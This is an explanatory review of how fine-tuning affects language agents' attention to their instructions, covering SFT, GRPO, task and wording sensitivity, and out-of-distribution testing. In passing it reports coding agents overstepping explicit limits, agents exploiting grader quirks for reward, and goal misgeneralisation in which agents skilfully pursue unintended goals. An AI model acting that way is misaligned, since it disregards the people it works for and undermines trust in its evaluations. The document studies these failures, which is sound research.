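# Testing whether fine-tuned language agents follow changed instructions in unseen environments

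## Language agents, fine-tuning and the risk of ignoring the instruction

A language agent is a language model that acts in steps. It reads an instruction and a description of an environment, such as a web shop or a simulated kitchen, then writes an action as text and gets the result back as text. It continues until it reaches the goal or runs out of steps. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses booking a flight to illustrate how an agent differs from an ordinary language model. The model can explain how to book the flight, while the agent can go to the airline's website, fill in the forms and pay.

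Developers often fine-tune language agents by training a general model further on episodes from the environment where it will work. This can improve performance greatly. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), Xi, Guo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, completed 13% of its household tasks before fine-tuning and 92% after. But an agent can score well while paying little attention to the user's instruction, because the surroundings and recent history are often enough to predict the next action. This becomes a problem when the user asks for something else. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports of coding agents that overstepped explicit limits, including one that made many changes after being told to make none. These reports are anecdotes and don't establish the cause, so a controlled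 test is needed to find it.

### The agent loop

Each step involves three things. The instruction, $g$, states the goal or the rules of the task. The context, $c$, is everything else the agent sees: its past actions, the current observation and, in some environments, a menu of available actions. The response, $y$, is what the agent writes, usually some reasoning followed by one action. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation, which is added to the context for the next step. At the end, a reward, often 1 or 0, records whether the episode reached the goal.

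Papers differ on whether the instruction is part of the context. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, a method in which the model writes out thoughts between its actions, defined the context as all observations and actions so far. In their household episodes, the goal is the last sentence of the opening observation, so it is part of the context. This causes no problem when running an agent, but testing whether the agent uses its goal requires separating the goal from the rest of the context. Liu and colleagues therefore write the input as a pair, $x = (g, c)$, so that they can vary one and keep the other fixed.

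A sample episode in *ReAct* illustrates the loop. The instruction, generated from a template, is "put a clean lettuce in diningtable". The opening observation lists the kitchen's furniture, including thirteen cabinets, but not the location of any lettuce. The agent goes to the fridge, finds it closed, opens it, and sees a cup, an egg and two potatoes. It then goes to the dining table and finds a lettuce among the objects there. It picks up the lettuce, carries it to the sink basin, washes it, returns to the dining table and puts it down. The episode takes eight commands.

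The agent's next action depends heavily on the instruction at some steps of this episode and hardly at all at others. The lettuce was on the dining table from the start, so the word "clean" is the only reason to touch it. But an agent that holds a lettuce and stands at a sink will most likely wash it, and a reader could guess that command from the last two lines of the record with the goal blanked out. The choice of destination depends on the goal again, but once the agent is standing at the table with the washed lettuce, putting it down is the obvious move.

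### The environments

The kitchen comes from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text simulation of household chores with six task types across 120 rooms. The training goals come from two sentence templates per task type, and a failed command returns only "Nothing happens."

ScienceWorld is the laboratory counterpart. Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *ScienceWorld*, took 30 tasks from ten topics of elementary-school science, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity and then placing it in a blue box if it does and a green box if it does not. (Nothing in the laboratory reveals which colour stands for which answer; only the instruction does.)

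In *WebShop* (2022), Yao, Chen and colleagues built a mock online store with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 instructions from crowd workers. The agent searches, clicks through product pages, selects options such as size or colour, and buys.

BabyAI (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) is a grid world of coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. It has 19 levels of increasing difficulty, with instructions in a small artificial subset of English, such as "go to the red ball".

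Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a common benchmark for planning, partly because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The text version in *RAGEN* (2025) gives the agent the same instruction in every puzzle, to push all boxes onto the targets. Sokoban therefore has no ready-made alternative goals, and an experimenter who wants to change the instruction there has to change the rules or the names of the moves.

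### Two ways to fine-tune an agent

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce recorded responses. Given $N$ recorded steps, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log \pi_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid g_i, c_i, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $g_i$, $c_i$ and $y_i$ are the instruction, context and recorded response of step $i$. The response has $|y_i|$ tokens (words or pieces of words), $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{i,<t}$ are the tokens before it. The probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to $y_{i,t}$ is written $\pi_\theta$. The inner average, with its minus sign, is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the response, which is lower when the model gives the recorded tokens higher probabilities. A single token has an NLL of about 0.11 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9,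 and about 2.3 if the model gave it 0.1.

Fine-tuning can use a modest amount of data. Liu and colleagues used between 1,400 and 1,525 examples per environment and 800 updates on batches of eight, so training went through each recorded step four or five times.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does without recorded responses. The model makes its own attempts, a reward scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The variant that dominates work on language agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts, came from the DeepSeekMath project and saves the cost of a second model that estimates how well an attempt ought to go. The other attempts at the same task serve as the yardstick instead. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

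$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training then raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of attempts with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by shifting these probabilities, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy.

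Xi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used groups of eight attempts. If two attempts succeed with reward 1 and six fail with reward 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure has an advantage of about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

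GRPO compares the attempts within a group, which all share one instruction, so it never compares the same behaviour under two different instructions.

### Two routes to the same recorded action

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, with a desk also available. The recorded next action is to place the book on the shelf. A model can predict this action from the instruction, which says to put the book on the shelf, or from the preceding actions, since picking something up and carrying it to a shelf usually ends with leaving it there. If both methods give the recorded action the same probability, they have the same loss, so SFT does not favour the one that uses the instruction. Similarly, in a shopping task, a model can predict the click on the buy button because the product meets the requirements, or because a selection has been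 made for every option and a purchase tends to come next.

The equality is not a law. It holds to the extent that the context already determines the action in the training data, and information theory puts a figure on the remainder. Per response, the best loss that a model can reach from the context alone exceeds the best loss it can reach with the instruction as well by

$$H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid g, c) = I(y; g \mid c)$$

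where $H$ is conditional entropy, the average unpredictability of the response given what stands behind the bar, and $I$ is conditional mutual information, that is, what the instruction adds about the response once the context is known. Suppose that in 95 of every 100 recorded moments with a book in hand beside a shelf the next action is to place it there, and that in the other five the agent walks on to the desk. A model that ignores the goal and simply bets 95 to 5 pays an average of 0.2 for the choice of action. A model that reads the goal perfectly pays nothing. So there is some pressure to read the goal, but it is weak, and it vanishes if the recordings contain no exceptions.

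Recorded episodes tend to contain few steps where the history suggests one action and the instruction another, because the person or scripted expert who produced them was following the instruction. If the expert walked to a shelf because the instruction named it, the goal can be inferred from the history by the time the expert is beside the book. Successful demonstrations are therefore especially poor data for teaching a model that the goal still matters late in an episode. Training data that paired the same context with several goals, each requiring a different action, would separate following the instruction from relying on the history, but there is no particular reason to expect such pairs in ordinary collections of episodes.

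In RL, the training pressure comes from the reward, which depends on the goal. An agent whose habits lead it to the wrong shelf fails, and training weakens those habits. But when a habit happens to suit the goal, the agent gets the same reward whether or not it consulted the instruction, so success remains ambiguous.

A model could therefore fit its training data without much use of the instruction, but whether models do so is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuned agents often repeat a recorded action after a change of goal has made it wrong. They offer the two routes as a possible explanation, but concede that they have not fully explained why training pushes models towards observations and away from task descriptions.

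### Why an ordinary test score does not settle it

A test on fresh tasks usually will not expose an agent that ignores its instruction, because the fresh tasks come from the same source as the training tasks and share their regularities. For example, if carrying a book to a shelf nearly always ends with the book on the shelf in the training recordings, the same will be true in the test episodes.

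In BabyAI's easiest level, the agent has to go to the only object in a room, and Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues note that it can do this without understanding any language. A perfect score on that level is therefore no evidence that the agent follows instructions. Their GoToLocal level adds other objects to the room, so the agent needs the instruction to know which one to go to.

WebShop shows a subtler form of the problem. A purchase earns partial credit for the share of requirements it meets (attributes, options and price limit), and the score is reduced if the product is the wrong type. Yao and colleagues tried a fixed rule that uses the instruction only as a search query, pasting in the full text and buying the first result without selecting any options. The rule scored 45.6 out of 100, against 62.4 for their best trained agent. Complete success, where the purchase meets every requirement,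 was far rarer, at 9.6% of episodes for the rule and 28.7% for the agent. Complete success is clearly the better measure here, though it does not show how the agent achieved it.

Even testing on new puzzles cannot show that an agent follows the instruction if the instruction never varies. The Sokoban training and test sets in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) share no layouts, which guards against memorised solutions, but an agent that had never read the order to push the boxes onto the targets could still pass. Xi and colleagues observe that most evaluations of RL-trained agents use the training environment, often with closely overlapping tasks.

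A better test has to settle what to change, what to measure and what to compare the result with.

The most direct test is to change the instruction and keep the context fixed. If "desk" replaces "shelf" in the book example, an agent that checks its goal will act differently from one that continues the sequence. Changing the environment instead removes the familiar sequences that an agent could rely on. But a new environment usually also brings new commands and new kinds of observation, so an agent may fail because it cannot operate in it, even if it attends closely to the instruction.

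A test can measure the agent's next action at a chosen moment, its prediction loss on a given response, or its episode success, which is the share of complete attempts that reach the stated goal. These measures can give different results. An agent that wrongly leaves the book on the shelf may pick it up again two steps later and finish the task, whereas a wrong purchase in WebShop ends the episode.

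If a fine-tuned agent repeats the old action in one case out of ten after its goal changes, it may have learned the habit during fine-tuning, or the base model (the model before fine-tuning) may already have had the weakness. Both models need to be tested to tell which. A developer who adds a term to the training objective to make the agent follow its instruction also needs a baseline agent that starts from the same model and has the same data and training budget but lacks the added term. Otherwise, any improvement could come from the extra training instead of the term.

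## Two kinds of instruction sensitivity, one wanted and one not

Replacing "shelf" with "desk" in the book example changes the goal. Task sensitivity is how far the agent's action changes when the goal changes and the context does not, and it should be high. Changing "put the book on the desk" to "place the book on top of the desk" keeps the goal the same, so a good agent acts as before. Wording sensitivity, which should be low, is how much success varies when only the phrasing changes.

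Consider a shopping agent that always buys the first product on the page. It buys the same item whether the user asks for a red kettle, a kettle in red, or a kettle whose colour must be red, so it gets a perfect score on a paraphrase test that measures whether success varies with phrasing. It still buys the first product when the user asks for a blue kettle. Its wording sensitivity is zero, which is desirable, but its task sensitivity is also zero, so the agent is useless because it ignores what the user asks for.

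Researchers often use "instruction sensitivity" for either property. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, uses it for variation across phrasings, where less is better, and *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) does the same for robots. But *Beyond Content Relevance* (2024), which like Choi's study concerns search, proposes a score called Weighted Instruction Sensitivity Evaluation that rewards a model for changing its ranking when the instruction changes. *Can Instructed Retrieval Models Really Support Exploration?* (2026) also treats sensitivity as desirable, in a section headed "Instruction Sensitivity", because it lets users steer the results. A claim that fine-tuning reduced instruction sensitivity could therefore describe an improvement or a loss, depending on how the paper uses the term.

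### Measuring wording sensitivity

Choi takes a fixed model $\theta$ and $K$ instructions $I_1, \dots, I_K$ that express the same task, and measures performance $M(\theta, I_k)$ on the same test items under each. Wording sensitivity is the standard deviation of the results:

$$S(\theta) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(M(\theta, I_k) - \bar{M}(\theta)\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{M}(\theta)$ is the average over the $K$ instructions. The effect of fine-tuning with a training instruction $T$ is $\Delta S_T = S_{\text{post}}^{T} - S_{\text{pre}}$, which is negative if performance became steadier.

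Choi applied this to Qwen3 models of three sizes. The models judged whether a passage answers a search query, answering only "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". Each training run used 10,000 query-passage pairs and one fixed instruction. Choi then had the models rank passages under ten paraphrases, none identical to a training instruction, and scored the rankings with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages come first. The table gives $S$ before and after fine-tuning with a short instruction and with a longer one that defines relevance in detail.

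| Model | Before | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 (−71%) | 0.0299 (−67%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 (−57%) | 0.0152 (−54%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 (−31%) | 0.0189 (+50%) |

The reductions at the two smaller sizes are statistically reliable, but neither change at 8B is, since both confidence intervals include zero. The difference between the two 8B results is reliable, at 0.0103 with a 95% interval from 0.0021 to 0.0173, so the choice of training instruction mattered there. A third training instruction differed from the short one by almost the same amount. Of two models from other families, Gemma-2-9B showed a difference in the same direction that was not reliable, and Mistral-7B did not show the pattern, so there is no reason to treat 8B as a general turning point.

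The measured change in $S$ also depends on how the model's answer is obtained. On a second dataset, of Amazon product searches, Choi tested Qwen3-8B with free generation and with forced choice, which takes whichever of the two labels has the higher probability under the model. With free generation, $S$ rose after fine-tuning from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction. With forced choice, it went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. Average accuracy was nearly the same under both methods, and more than 99.8% of the free answers were valid labels, so formatting errors don't explain the disagreement. The shifts are at most half a percentage point of accuracy, and neither trend deserves much weight, but a study that used only one method could easily have reported its trend as a finding.

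None of these are agent tasks, because the model gives one label per item, with no actions, history or feedback from an environment. The test also never changes the task, so $S$ would fall in the same way whether the model had become better at understanding paraphrases or had come to judge relevance regardless of what its prompt said. Choi lists task specialisation among several possible explanations and does not settle on one.

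For agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a ratio instead of a standard deviation:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

Here $\text{Acc}_0$ is the success rate with the original instructions and $\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}$ is the rate with paraphrases, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". The ratio is easy to read but can hide large differences in behavior. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time with the original wording, 90% with one paraphrase and 30% with another. The paraphrases average 60%, so the ratio is 1, even though the standard deviation across the two paraphrases is 42 points. The agent that buys the first product also gets a 1, provided it succeeds at all.

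Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, tested small agents trained with RL in a text version of BabyAI and in a household game. They presented the same information in four prompt formats: a plain list, the same list in another order, XML-like tags, and ordinary prose. After training on the plain list alone, two Flan-T5 models succeeded in over 90% of household episodes with that format, compared with at most 45% before training, but did markedly worse with the others. Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting. The result seems to conflict with Choi's, but the experiments differ in almost every way. Aissi and colleagues used RL instead of SFT, tested older models, and rearranged the whole prompt instead of rewording an instruction. Whether fine-tuning makes an agent more or less sensitive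 to wording probably has no general answer.

### Rephrased commands for robots

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a command into a robot's movements. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested two of them in simulation. One, π0.5, turned on a stove in every trial when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% of trials when told to "switch on the hot plate". The other, π0, put an eggplant on a sponge in 69% of trials when the command called the eggplant purple and in 8% when the command left out the colour, even though the model's developers had fine-tuned it on rephrased commands to prevent this.

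The swings were much more common on tasks from the fine-tuning set. Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrasings for π0.5 on LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated tabletop tasks. On the fine-tuned tasks, 44% of the pairs differed significantly, by at least 18 points. On other tasks only 5% did, about what chance alone could produce at their significance threshold. Deliberately convoluted commands cut success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuned tasks and from 52% to 48% on the rest.

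π0.5 therefore looks more robust to paraphrasing on the tasks it never trained on. Watts and Cui suggest that this is because the policy attends to language only where training taught it to. A policy that succeeds half the time however the user words the command may be responding to the scene instead. They cite an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, in which neither paraphrases nor nonsense commands reduced accuracy, because the robot ignored the command, as the first-product agent does, and carried out the same memorised movement each time.

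Wording can also distort a test of new goals, since a command for a new goal nearly always uses new words. On twelve held-out tasks, π0 did 21 points worse when the command contained nouns absent from its training language. The gap shrank to 3 points when Watts and Cui searched for the best phrasing of each task, so much of the apparent failure on new tasks came from unfamiliar wording.

The choice of paraphrases also affects the result. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* reports success rates from 51% to 82% across robot models on LIBERO-Para, a set of paraphrased LIBERO commands, and warns that a single figure for language robustness would depend heavily on how the testers wrote the paraphrases. A paraphrase also has to keep the goal the same, which can be hard. Watts and Cui discarded eight of 23 significant sets for π0.5 because the reworded noun could have referred to another object in the scene,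 so the robot's apparent error might have been a reasonable interpretation.

### Testing both properties in the same situation

An experimenter can avoid rewarding agents that ignore their instructions by pairing each paraphrase with a real change of task. Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) do this in *One Word, Different Action*, using 85 situations recorded from a real robot. They fix the situation $s$ and the list of possible actions, and write $a^*(x, s)$ for the correct decision under instruction $x$. The correct decision stays the same under a paraphrase $x^+$, so $a^*(x^+, s) = a^*(x, s)$, but differs under an instruction $x^-$ that changes the task, so $a^*(x^-, s) \neq a^*(x, s)$.

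Both scores require correct decisions. Decision invariance is the share of paraphrase pairs in which the model gets both decisions right and they match. Decision sensitivity is the share of changed-task pairs in which it gets both right and they differ. An agent that always chose the same action could still score above zero on invariance if that action was correct for some pairs, but its sensitivity would be zero.

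All four language models in the study scored higher on invariance than on sensitivity. GLM-5 scored 0.96 on invariance and 0.84 on sensitivity, OLMo-2-7B 0.81 and 0.67, Mistral-7B 0.76 and 0.70, and Qwen2.5-7B 0.66 and 0.47. The gap is consistent with a tendency to stick with an answer, though the changed instructions may have been harder. The models chose from a written list and no robot moved, so the scores measure single decisions, not full episodes.

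*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies a similar design to robot policies. For each of ten tasks and ten starting positions, it pairs the same observation with the original command, a paraphrase, and the command for a different task.

### Task sensitivity as mutual information

A definition of task sensitivity should cover any set of goals and any agent. Let $C$ be the context, $G$ the goal and $A$ the agent's action. Task sensitivity is then the conditional mutual information from the previous section, with the agent's own action in place of the recorded response:

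$$I(A;G \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid G, C)$$

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this quantity to model how well a robot follows language, and acknowledges that this is an assumption.

The definition has a useful consequence. The joint uncertainty about action and goal, given the context, can be split up in either order:

$$H(A \mid C) + H(G \mid A, C) = H(G \mid C) + H(A \mid G, C)$$

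Moving terms across gives $I(A;G \mid C) = H(G \mid C) - H(G \mid A, C)$. The last term is an entropy over a discrete set of goals and cannot be negative, so

$$I(A;G \mid C) \leq H(G \mid C)$$

Task sensitivity cannot exceed the uncertainty about the goal that remains once the context is known. If each context occurs with only one goal, that uncertainty is zero, so every agent's measured task sensitivity is also zero.

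Suppose a page offers a red kettle, listed first, and a blue one. The table uses natural logarithms, so its entries are in the same units as the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

| Requests for red | What the agent does | Success | $H(G \mid C)$ | $I(A;G \mid C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Buys the requested colour | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 50% | Buys the requested colour nine times in ten | 90% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
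| 50% | Always buys red | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 50% | Always buys the other colour | 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | Buys the requested colour | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 95% | Always buys red | 95% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 100% | Buys the requested colour | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | Always buys red | 100% | 0 | 0 |

When all requests are for red, the obedient agent and the one that ignores its instruction get the same score. The bound also limits how much a model can reduce its SFT loss by reading the goal, since that reduction is the mutual information in the data. An agent therefore cannot learn to use the goal from data in which each context comes with only one goal, because using it does not lower the loss.

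In the fourth row, an agent that always buys the wrong colour has the highest possible task sensitivity, because mutual information measures dependence regardless of correctness. A test therefore also needs to measure success.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, argue that ordinary robot data come close to the one-goal case. Operators tend to record one task many times in one scene, so when a cabinet is in view, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet". *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) adds that each recording pairs many images with a single command, so most images nearly determine the command.

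Lian and colleagues tested the idea by training one policy on images alone and comparing it with a policy that also received commands. In three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, each scene appears with only one task. The image-only policy succeeded in 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of trials in these groups, against 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for the full policy. In the fourth group, LIBERO-Goal, several tasks share the same scene, and the image-only policy succeeded in 9.8% of trials, against 97.4% for the full policy. LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks, so 9.8% is roughly what a policy would get by picking one at random.

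Policies that did receive commands in training show a related pattern. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that swapping a noun in the command had a limited effect on two policies in the three groups with one task per scene, and a larger effect in LIBERO-Goal.

A model that used its instruction before fine-tuning may keep doing so, since training on data of this kind does not train it to stop. Lian and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they write that the bound prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction. The bound also concerns the distribution the data are drawn from and tells us little about exact repeats. In a large dataset almost every context is unique and so occurs with one goal, yet models trained on such data can learn to follow instructions. The problem arises when the goal of a new example can be guessed well from its context. The direct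 remedy is to make that guess harder, as Glossop and colleagues do by adding alternative commands, with matching actions, to existing recordings.

### Incompetence and competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent with low task sensitivity may fail after its goal changes because it cannot do the new task, or because it is skilfully doing something else. Low task sensitivity alone does not show which. Reinforcement learning researchers call the second case goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend.

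In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give an example of each failure in a single environment. They studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order while a bot demonstrated it. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is plain incompetence. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully past the obstacles and followed it, incurring repeated penalties. It had learned to follow the bot. The penalties were part of its observations, so it had the information it needed to change course.

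Under their definition, the agent in the new situation must have the abilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. Provisionally, an agent has an ability if a little further tuning would bring it out.

The best-known case is from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided enemies and pits as well as before, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

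It is encouraging that 2% was enough, but a share that small is not guaranteed to be. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training in which only a share $\alpha$ of situations distinguishes the true goal from a substitute. Total reward is scaled from 0 to 1, and training stops at some policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. The paper proves that if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training might accept a policy that pursues the substitute everywhere. In the kettle example, when 95% of requests are for red, always buying red loses only 5% of the reward, so training that tolerates a shortfall of that size may settle on that policy.

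Language models can fail this way without any further training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When the model was next asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after being told. It could do the sum, but the examples had led it to ask a question first.

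The coin and sphere examples involve no changing instruction, so they apply to language agents by analogy. For a language agent, the intended goal is to do what the instruction says, and the substitute is to do what usually comes next in such a context. In their study of task insensitivity, Liu and colleagues look for this substitute by measuring source-action persistence, the share of responses that repeat the recorded action after a new goal has made it wrong. An agent that produced gibberish under the new goal would have low persistence but be no better at following instructions, so a test has to check competence separately.

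One way to do so is to count failures only on items that the model can solve. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave Qwen3.5 models the same question under a standard instruction and a conflicting one, such as to choose an incorrect option. With $y$ as the correct answer to the standard question, and $\hat{y}^{\text{s}}$ and $\hat{y}^{\text{ns}}$ as the model's answers under the standard and conflicting instructions, their failure rate is

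$$\text{IFFR} = P\left(\hat{y}^{\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y\right)$$

On a reading test for middle-school pupils, the rate was 96% for the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) and 4% for the largest (27 billion). The small model could answer these questions and kept answering them correctly when told not to. The measure is harder to interpret for arithmetic, where the conflicting instruction was to give twice the answer. A model that tried to double the answer and got it wrong would not count as a failure, because its answer would no longer equal $y$.

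The distinction affects which remedy is likely to work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improving a planning agent's model of its environment would reduce incompetence, but could make matters worse if the agent planned towards the wrong goal, because it would reach that goal more reliably. By the same reasoning, more practice in an environment should help a language agent that cannot operate there, but may do nothing for one that operates well and disregards its instruction.

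Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history predicts which goal it will pursue in a new situation. They ran over 100 training pipelines in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a given colour and shape, and most then trained on another object in a second stage. Brown and Young then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

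A single score per object, fitted on part of the data, predicted which object the agents chose more often in 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally influenced their choices more than colour did. After the second stage, the agents still favoured features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about whatever was new in the second goal.

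These were small image-based networks that received no instructions, so the findings are at most weak evidence about language agents. Even in mazes, the feature an agent will favour is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, preferring colour to shape.

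## What counts as an unseen environment

Researchers often test fine-tuned agents in situations that the training did not cover, because a habit is easiest to detect where it no longer works. They call these situations unseen, held-out or out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning drawn from a different distribution than the training data. These labels don't specify what changed, which may be as small as the position of an egg or as large as the whole world in which the agent acts.

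### Five kinds of shift

Suppose developers fine-tune an agent on ALFWorld chores in which it cleans an object and puts it somewhere. The table lists five ways to test the agent, roughly in order of how much changes from training.

| Shift | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| New instance of a known task | Clean a lettuce in a kitchen with a different layout |
| Harder instance | Clean a lettuce that is in the last of thirteen closed cabinets |
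| Held-out task type | Heat a potato |
| Changed conditions in a known environment | Clean a lettuce at a sink that works only after the agent opens a valve |
| New environment | Buy a kettle in WebShop |

A tester can also rename the agent's actions or alter its tools, though this often means changing the instruction too.

The boundaries are not sharp. *MPO* (2025) gives a ScienceWorld example in which the training task is to boil water and the test task is to boil lead. The goals differ by only one word, but lead boils at about 1,750 °C, so the agent may need different equipment.

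New instances are the weakest of these tests because they share the regularities of the training tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* that these regularities include quirks an agent can exploit for reward during RL, such as the tool format, the way the grader reads answers, or the task templates.

### The same label for different tests

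ALFWorld's usual test data has 140 tasks in rooms that appear in the training data and 134 in new rooms. *Learning How to Remember* (2026) calls the new rooms out-of-distribution (OOD) environments, and both *MPO* and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) also describe the 134 tasks as OOD. But *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts every task from the training environment as in-domain, even if the room is new, and reserves OOD for environments absent from training. By that definition, the 134 tasks are in-domain for an agent trained on ALFWorld.

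The meanings of "seen" and "unseen" also vary between papers. In *NeSyPr* (2025), seen ALFWorld tasks have the same goals as the training tasks but different object positions, while unseen tasks are entirely new. *Connect the Dots* (2026) uses the clearer labels "in-domain OOD" for harder instances and longer sequences of tasks, and "cross-domain OOD" for domains absent from training.

*Align While Search* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists an ordinary SFT agent that succeeded in 79.3% of ALFWorld's seen tasks and 71.6% of its unseen ones. The unseen tasks take place in new rooms within the same environment, so these results don't show how well the agent would generalise to a new environment. Similarly, an extra training term that improves an agent's success in new rooms may do nothing for it in a web shop.

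"Unseen" also nearly always means unseen in fine-tuning. Language models are first pretrained on an enormous amount of text, and few researchers can check what was in it. ALFWorld dates from 2020 and WebShop from 2022, so the Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024, may well have been pretrained on descriptions or transcripts of both. Mehta and colleagues say they cannot inspect their model's pretraining data and so do not claim that their test benchmarks were new to it. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of trends in RL environments, attributes strong transfer in mathematics, code and science to how common these subjects are in pretraining data, and finds very little transfer in sparsely covered areas such as abstract logic. A model's success in a "new" environment may therefore depend partly on knowledge from pretraining.

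### Changes within a familiar environment

Agents trained on easy tasks also do well on harder tasks in the same environment. Xi and colleagues sorted the tasks in each environment by how well the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did on them before training. After training on only the easy WebShop tasks, this model's score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on easy ALFWorld tasks went from 8.0 to 82.0 on the hard ones. The hard tasks were probably hard partly because the models were unfamiliar with the environment, and practice on easy tasks makes them familiar with it.

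Moving objects within a familiar layout tests habit more directly. Bae and colleagues gave an SFT agent search tasks in homes with layouts similar to those in training but with objects in different places. In 84.5% of its searches, the agent visited the rooms in an order it had learned in training. Some repetition is reasonable, since a learned order may be a good first guess. Fine-tuning is also not the only cause, because GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, was repetitive too. Only 21% of its action sequences were distinct, even though every run had a different layout and target location. But more than half of the SFT agent's failures came in searches that followed a learned order, and Bae and colleagues conclude that the agent was not adapting to what it observed.

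Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, study such changes systematically with agents that work in a computer's command line. They write a task as $(I, E, G)$, where $I$ is the instruction, $E$ the environment and $G$ the grader that checks the result. Their method, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), replaces $E$ with a changed environment $E'$ and keeps the instruction and the grader. A language model examines successful attempts at the task, identifies an assumption that they relied on, and changes the environment to make it false. For example, if an attempt saved its output in a certain folder, AGNI may make that folder read-only. The adaptation gap is the resulting loss of success:

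$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}$$

Here $P_{\text{base}}$ and $P_{\text{novel}}$ are the agent's success rates in the original and the changed environments.

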